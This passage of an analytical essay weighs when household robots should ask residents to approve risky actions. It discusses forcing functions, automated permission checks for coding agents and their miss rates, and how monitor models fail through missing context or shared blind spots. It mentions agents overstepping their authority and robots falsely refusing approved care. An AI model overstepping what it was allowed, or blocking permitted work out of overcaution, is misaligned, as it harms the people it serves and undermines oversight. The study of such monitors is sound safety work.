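If a robot uses only one forcing function, it should direct the person's attention to the fact that decides whether the action is safe. When the robot asks about a bottle of unknown liquid, the person should have to say what is in it and how they know. If a lamp's cord is caught, the person should have to look at the cord, and "What is the cord touching?" would prompt this better than a general request to think carefully.

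### Who benefits

Forcing functions may help some people much more than others. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether the benefit depended on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), which also mattered in the study of partial explanations. They split participants in half by their scores on a four-item questionnaire.

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of high scorers who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The gains were more similar on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, where high scorers rose from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%, both statistically significant. So the evidence of unequal benefit comes mostly from the harder task. A household query that asks for one familiar fact may give people who enjoy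 thinking little advantage.

The high scorers, who gained most from the forcing designs, also trusted and liked them less than the simple ones, while low scorers rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people less inclined to think hard, since they seem to accept it and may gain more from it, but the study did not test this. Applying the idea would also require the robot to give its residents a personality test, or infer the result from their behaviour, and then treat members of the same household differently.

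### Residents with impairments

Participants in these experiments could read a screen and use a keyboard, and their average age was between 28 and 38 in the studies that report one. Many of the people who would gain most from a household robot are older or disabled. We mostly have to infer how forcing functions would affect them, because these experiments don't report results for people with impaired memory, speech or movement.

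Someone with poor memory may forget the question during a ten-second pause, so the robot should repeat it when the pause ends. Asking the resident to answer first is riskier, because they may confidently say "water" about a bottle they filled with descaler last month. The robot shouldn't assume an answer is right because the resident made an effort to remember. It can show a photograph of them filling the bottle, if the household has agreed to the camera, or leave the bottle where it is. Repeating "next to the bleach" is easier for the resident than recalling what is in the bottle, but it proves only that they heard the last few words.

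If the robot requires a spoken phrase and can't understand a resident with a speech impairment, it will block approvals that the resident has thought about carefully. The robot would log these as refusals, which a manufacturer might mistake for caution. The resident needs another way to answer, such as pointing or choosing on a screen, and it should demand as much thought as speaking the phrase. A single "Confirm" button would be easy to use but would give people who can't speak less protection. Choosing the neighbouring object from three pictures would be closer to saying its name in the thought it requires.

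A resident who can't easily move may be unable to follow the advice "Have a look at it", but the robot can bring the bottle to them and turn it slowly so they can see every side. Someone with a tremor could find it slow, painful or impossible to drag a finger along a line of text or retype it, so those designs shouldn't be the only way to say yes.

False refusals also do more harm to these residents. A person who can walk to the sink can put the bottle away after the robot has given up, but someone who relies on a robot to fetch drinks or heat food may have to go without until a carer arrives if their approval is blocked. The robot should therefore let each resident answer in a way that suits them, and should not use forcing functions for routine care that the resident has already chosen.

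### Whether forcing becomes a habit

Anything a resident does every day in the same kitchen can become automatic. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* describes habits as fast, automatic behaviours that emerge in stable contexts, and notes that people are likely to develop them around devices they use often. A forcing function that always repeats the same question at the same point provides such a context, so after a month a resident could say "next to the bleach, go ahead" with as little thought as "yes".

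The experiments on blocking dialogs are somewhat encouraging because the designs that made people interact with the key text kept working after many repetitions. But those repetitions happened within minutes, and people got faster at dismissing every kind of dialog, including the ones that blocked them. The three-week app-store experiment varied only how warnings looked, so it can't show how quickly a forcing function would lose its effect.

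The designs probably fail in different ways. After a few days, a resident can learn to sit through a delay without considering the proposal, because the wait is the same every time. Asking the resident to repeat where an object will go works for longer only if the answer changes from one query to the next. If the answer is usually the cupboard under the sink, the resident will soon give it without listening. Asking the resident to name an assumption has the same weakness, since "that it's safe" fits almost any plan. The robot can reduce the problem by using forcing functions rarely and asking about whichever fact matters this time, such as the contents of a bottle, the position of a cord or the age of some leftovers.

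A home trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning households to an ordinary question, a delay, or a request to state the key fact. It would compare the groups' catch rates and false refusal rates in weeks 1, 4 and 12, and should count households that switch off the queries as well as those that keep answering. If each home received one planted query in each of those weeks, the trial would need roughly 90 homes per design to detect a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%.

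## Whether to ask the resident at all

Designers who improve a query's wording or timing, or add forcing functions, assume that a person should make the decision. Some makers of coding agents no longer assume this. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. If the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts.

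The argument for doing the same in a home runs as follows:

1. People who approve one proposal after another miss most of the hazards.
2. A second AI model misses fewer.
3. The person and the model judge the same thing from the same information.
4. So the model should decide, and the robot should stop asking.

Willison accepts this reasoning for coding agents but notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The reasoning is sound if all three premises hold, but in a home they often don't.

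### How often people and checks miss hazards

People miss most hazards in some settings. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but participants in Yan's study blocked nearly 60% of the bad actions.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check, though less clearly. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

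The share of hazards a check misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company says the check is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents 128 software maintenance tasks with vague instructions, such as a request to delete old files without saying whose. The table shows how the agents' automated checks handled actions that the answer key allowed or ruled out.

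| Agent | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |

None of the checks reliably distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones, though each was tested on only 24 to 84 forbidden actions. The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked 2% or 3% of the permitted ones.

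Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. Codex's check missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions with the stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's check missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on many actions and the software counts a refusal as a block. Claude Code's check also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

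Facts about the objects didn't help much by themselves either. When the researchers ran several models through the same procedure, misses stayed at around 60% even if the models could also see who owned each file. Once the requests included the rules, the same facts cut misses from 9% to 1%. The benchmark's requests are vague on purpose, so its miss rates aren't typical of coding. But "clear the table" is just as vague, and a household has rules that nobody has told the robot.

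### What a second model can't see

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the check evaluated the same command. At home, a resident may have much more information than a second model. The robot's photographs might show the model a spray bottle of clear liquid and some pills on a table. The resident may have filled the bottle themselves, and may know whose pills they are and whether the owner forgot them or left them out as a reminder.

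A second model may also make the same mistakes as the robot. Suppose the robot and the second model each overlook 10% of visible hazards. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the hazards get past both, but if they overlook the same hazards, 10% do, and the second model catches nothing the robot missed.

*Look Before You Jump In* gives some support to a separate check for risk. Ten of the twelve models recognised more than 87% of the hazardous instructions when they were only asked whether an instruction was risky. When the models controlled the robot, only two safely refused in more than 70% of episodes. However, the researchers asked only about hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

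The same benchmark suggests that different models can share blind spots. Its twelve models came from eight developers, yet together they refused only 6.7% of the poisoning tasks when controlling the robot. Every hazard was also visible to the camera. The simulated objects had no contents, so the researchers left out chemical burns and gas leaks. The good scores for recognising risk therefore don't measure whether the models would recognise the danger in an unlabelled bottle.

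*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors for unsafe actions in homes and found "critical bottlenecks" in their ability to detect these actions.

Designers can make a second model more independent by controlling what it receives. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its check so that they can't influence the check's decision. A household check could likewise receive the photographs and the planned action without the robot's theory that a bottle near the watering can must hold water. The check still needs the raw observations. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a command to cancel a computing job often gave only the job's number. Even with the rules stated, models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they weren't shown what the agent had looked up, compared with 4% when they were.

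Many queries don't require knowledge that only the resident has. Anyone can see that a box of tissues shouldn't go on a lit burner, or medicine within a baby's reach. Asking the resident about these adds little protection and uses up their attention. That is a good reason to automate these decisions, but it doesn't apply to the decision about the spray bottle.

### Sorting queries by what is missing

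In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) propose that a robot look again when the missing information is in the world and ask when it is in the user's mind. For safety queries, it helps to divide these two cases further.

| Who can supply what is missing | Example | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot, by looking again | The bottle's label faces the wall | Turns the bottle and reads it |
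| A general safety rule or a second model | Oven cleaner would go beside the baby food | Picks another place without asking |
| The resident, as a matter of fact | The resident filled an unlabelled bottle | Asks what is in it |
| The resident, as a matter of preference | The mugs could go on either shelf | Asks later, in a batch |
| Nobody | A previous tenant left an unlabelled bottle | Leaves it where it is |

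The robot should work down the table, because looking again and applying rules take none of the resident's time.

Liu and Yang tested whether a robot could look again instead of asking, using an arm with a camera on its hand and nine arrangements of books and boxes. In five of them, the requested object was in view but a detail such as small print was hard to make out. The robot that moved its camera chose correctly all five times without asking anything. Two methods that asked without looking again were just as accurate, but needed a question each time. A robot that did neither was right twice. In one case, the robot that moved its camera needed 16 new views to tell two volumes of a book apart.

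In two other arrangements, the medicine the user wanted was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. In one of these, a robot that hadn't looked around asked about a different box, the user said yes, and the robot chose the wrong medicine. Each method had only one trial per arrangement, but the case shows why a robot should look around for an item before asking the user about it.

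A robot also can't settle every question by looking. Someone may have refilled a bottle labelled "glass cleaner" with descaler, so a robot shouldn't treat the label on a refillable bottle as conclusive. Liu and Yang acknowledge that users may know things about an object's identity or history that its appearance doesn't show, but they didn't test cases where the user's knowledge and the object's appearance conflict.

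A general rule can let a robot act safely even when it lacks a relevant fact. For example, a robot that never stores an unidentified liquid beside bleach will keep an unlabeled spray bottle out of the bleach cupboard, whatever the bottle contains. Preventing toxic gas then doesn't depend on the resident's attention, and the resident's answer only helps the robot find a more useful place for the bottle.

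Households can also state their rules in advance, such as "Nobody moves the blue pill box." When Yang and colleagues gave the agents the rules at the start, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But those rules came from the answer key and were complete, which a family's rules won't be. Willison prefers to deny agents access to anything that could cause harm. The household equivalent is a chemicals cupboard that the robot can't open.

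In *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, a robot should ask whenever the answer depends on someone's preferences but limit its questions about safety. The limit makes sense for its example of a safety question, which plate to use for chicken wings, because any microwave-safe plate will do and a rule can settle the choice. *AmbiK* also treats obvious questions as less of a nuisance when they concern safety. That is doubtful, since a resident who hears many of them may stop listening to the robot's other questions.

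If nobody knows the answer, the robot should leave the bottle alone. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) similarly classifies the questions that a robot should decline to answer, including those that depend on information it can't observe.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether to ask also depends on what the robot would do otherwise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that putting the bottle under the sink is hazardous. Count an accident as a loss of 200, leaving a harmless bottle out as a loss of 4 (the benefit of putting it away), and answering a query as a loss of 1. If c is the resident's catch rate and f the false refusal rate, the expected losses are:

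- acting without asking: 0.05 × 200 = 10
- leaving the bottle: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8
- asking: 1 + 0.05 × (1 − c) × 200 + 0.95 × f × 4

For a resident with a catch rate of 13.6% and a false refusal rate of 3%, asking loses about 9.8, which is hardly better than acting without asking and much worse than leaving the bottle. Anthropic's testers had that catch rate, and the 3% is a guess based on how often Claude Code users reject prompts. For a resident with a catch rate of 90% and a false refusal rate of 5%, asking loses about 2.2.

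At a false refusal rate of 5%, asking is better than leaving the bottle only if the catch rate is above about 74%. Yan's participants fell short of that, and Anthropic's testers fell further short. A high catch rate isn't enough by itself. When a dialog made people retype a permission, they caught 93% of dangerous requests but also refused 77% of harmless ones. At those rates, asking would lose about 4.6.

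The losses are invented, and the calculation assumes that the robot's 5% estimate is right, that every accident is equally bad and that leaving the bottle is harmless. It also ignores the effect of each query on the resident's attention to later ones. Changing only the chance of a hazard gives these expected losses:

| | 1% chance | 5% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act without asking | 2.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
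| Leave the bottle | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Ask a resident with rates of 90% and 5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Ask a resident with rates of 13.6% and 3% | 2.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |

Asking the more attentive resident is the best choice only when the chance of a hazard is between about 0.7% and 12%. Below that range, the robot should act without asking. Above that range, it should leave the bottle alone, because even this resident would approve one hazard in ten. Asking the less attentive resident is never the best choice.

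The same calculation works for an automated check, which takes none of the resident's time. If the check had the same rates as Claude Code's in the study by Yang and colleagues, it would lose about 0.9 when given the rules, less than asking a resident who never makes a mistake. Without the rules, it would lose about 6.8, more than leaving the bottle. These rates come from software maintenance, so they only illustrate how much the loss depends on whether the check has the information it needs.

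### When leaving things alone is risky

Leaving things as they are is a good default because it usually does little harm and the robot can act later. But it isn't always safe. If a toddler lives in the house and there is a 2% chance of an equally serious accident while the bottle stands on the worktop, the expected loss from leaving it there rises from 3.8 to 7.8.

Pills left on a table are a harder case. If the robot puts them away, someone may miss a dose, and if it leaves them, a child may swallow them. The robot should look for a precaution that guards against both risks, such as moving the pills to a high shelf, in the same order, and telling the resident at once where they are. If it can't move them safely, it should stay nearby and call someone.

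People who depend on the robot also lose more when it does nothing, so a manufacturer can't set the benefit of acting to the same value for every home.

### Who is responsible for a yes

When a resident approves an action, the robot can record the approval. If the robot puts a bottle of unknown liquid beside bleach, and the bottle later leaks and someone is hurt, the manufacturer may point to that record. But a resident who said yes to "May I put this away?" agreed only to tidying, because the robot mentioned neither the unknown liquid nor the bleach.

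Automated checks can make the same mistake about consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission for more than it covered. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

It is fair to hold a resident partly responsible if the robot told them what it planned and what it didn't know, and if they could find out the answer and refuse without much trouble. Even then, their responsibility should match what they contributed. A resident who says a bottle of descaler contains water is responsible for that mistake, but the manufacturer is responsible for how much the robot relies on the answer and whether it asked how the resident knew. *AmbiK* makes people who like their vegetables unwashed responsible for telling the robot. That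 is reasonable for a preference, but a resident can't warn the robot about a chemical reaction they have never heard of.

Under an EU directive that member countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive covers defective products, so a court would still have to decide whether a robot that stores unknown chemicals after a bare "yes" is defective. A manufacturer could also argue that the resident shared the blame. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

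For now, the oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act gives manufacturers little reason to collect approvals from residents. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The French occupational safety body EUROGIP explains that, under the amendment, the Act's technical requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery. For household robots that count as machinery, any such requirements would have to come through machinery law. The European Commission can now amend that law to include them, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026).

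Liability also affects how often a robot asks. Answering takes the resident's time, but the manufacturer may have to pay for an accident. If a recorded yes made the resident pay instead, the manufacturer would gain by having the robot ask about everything, even in a home where nobody listens to the questions. A manufacturer that remains liable whatever the resident answers has a financial reason to have the robot ask only when the answer is likely to prevent harm.
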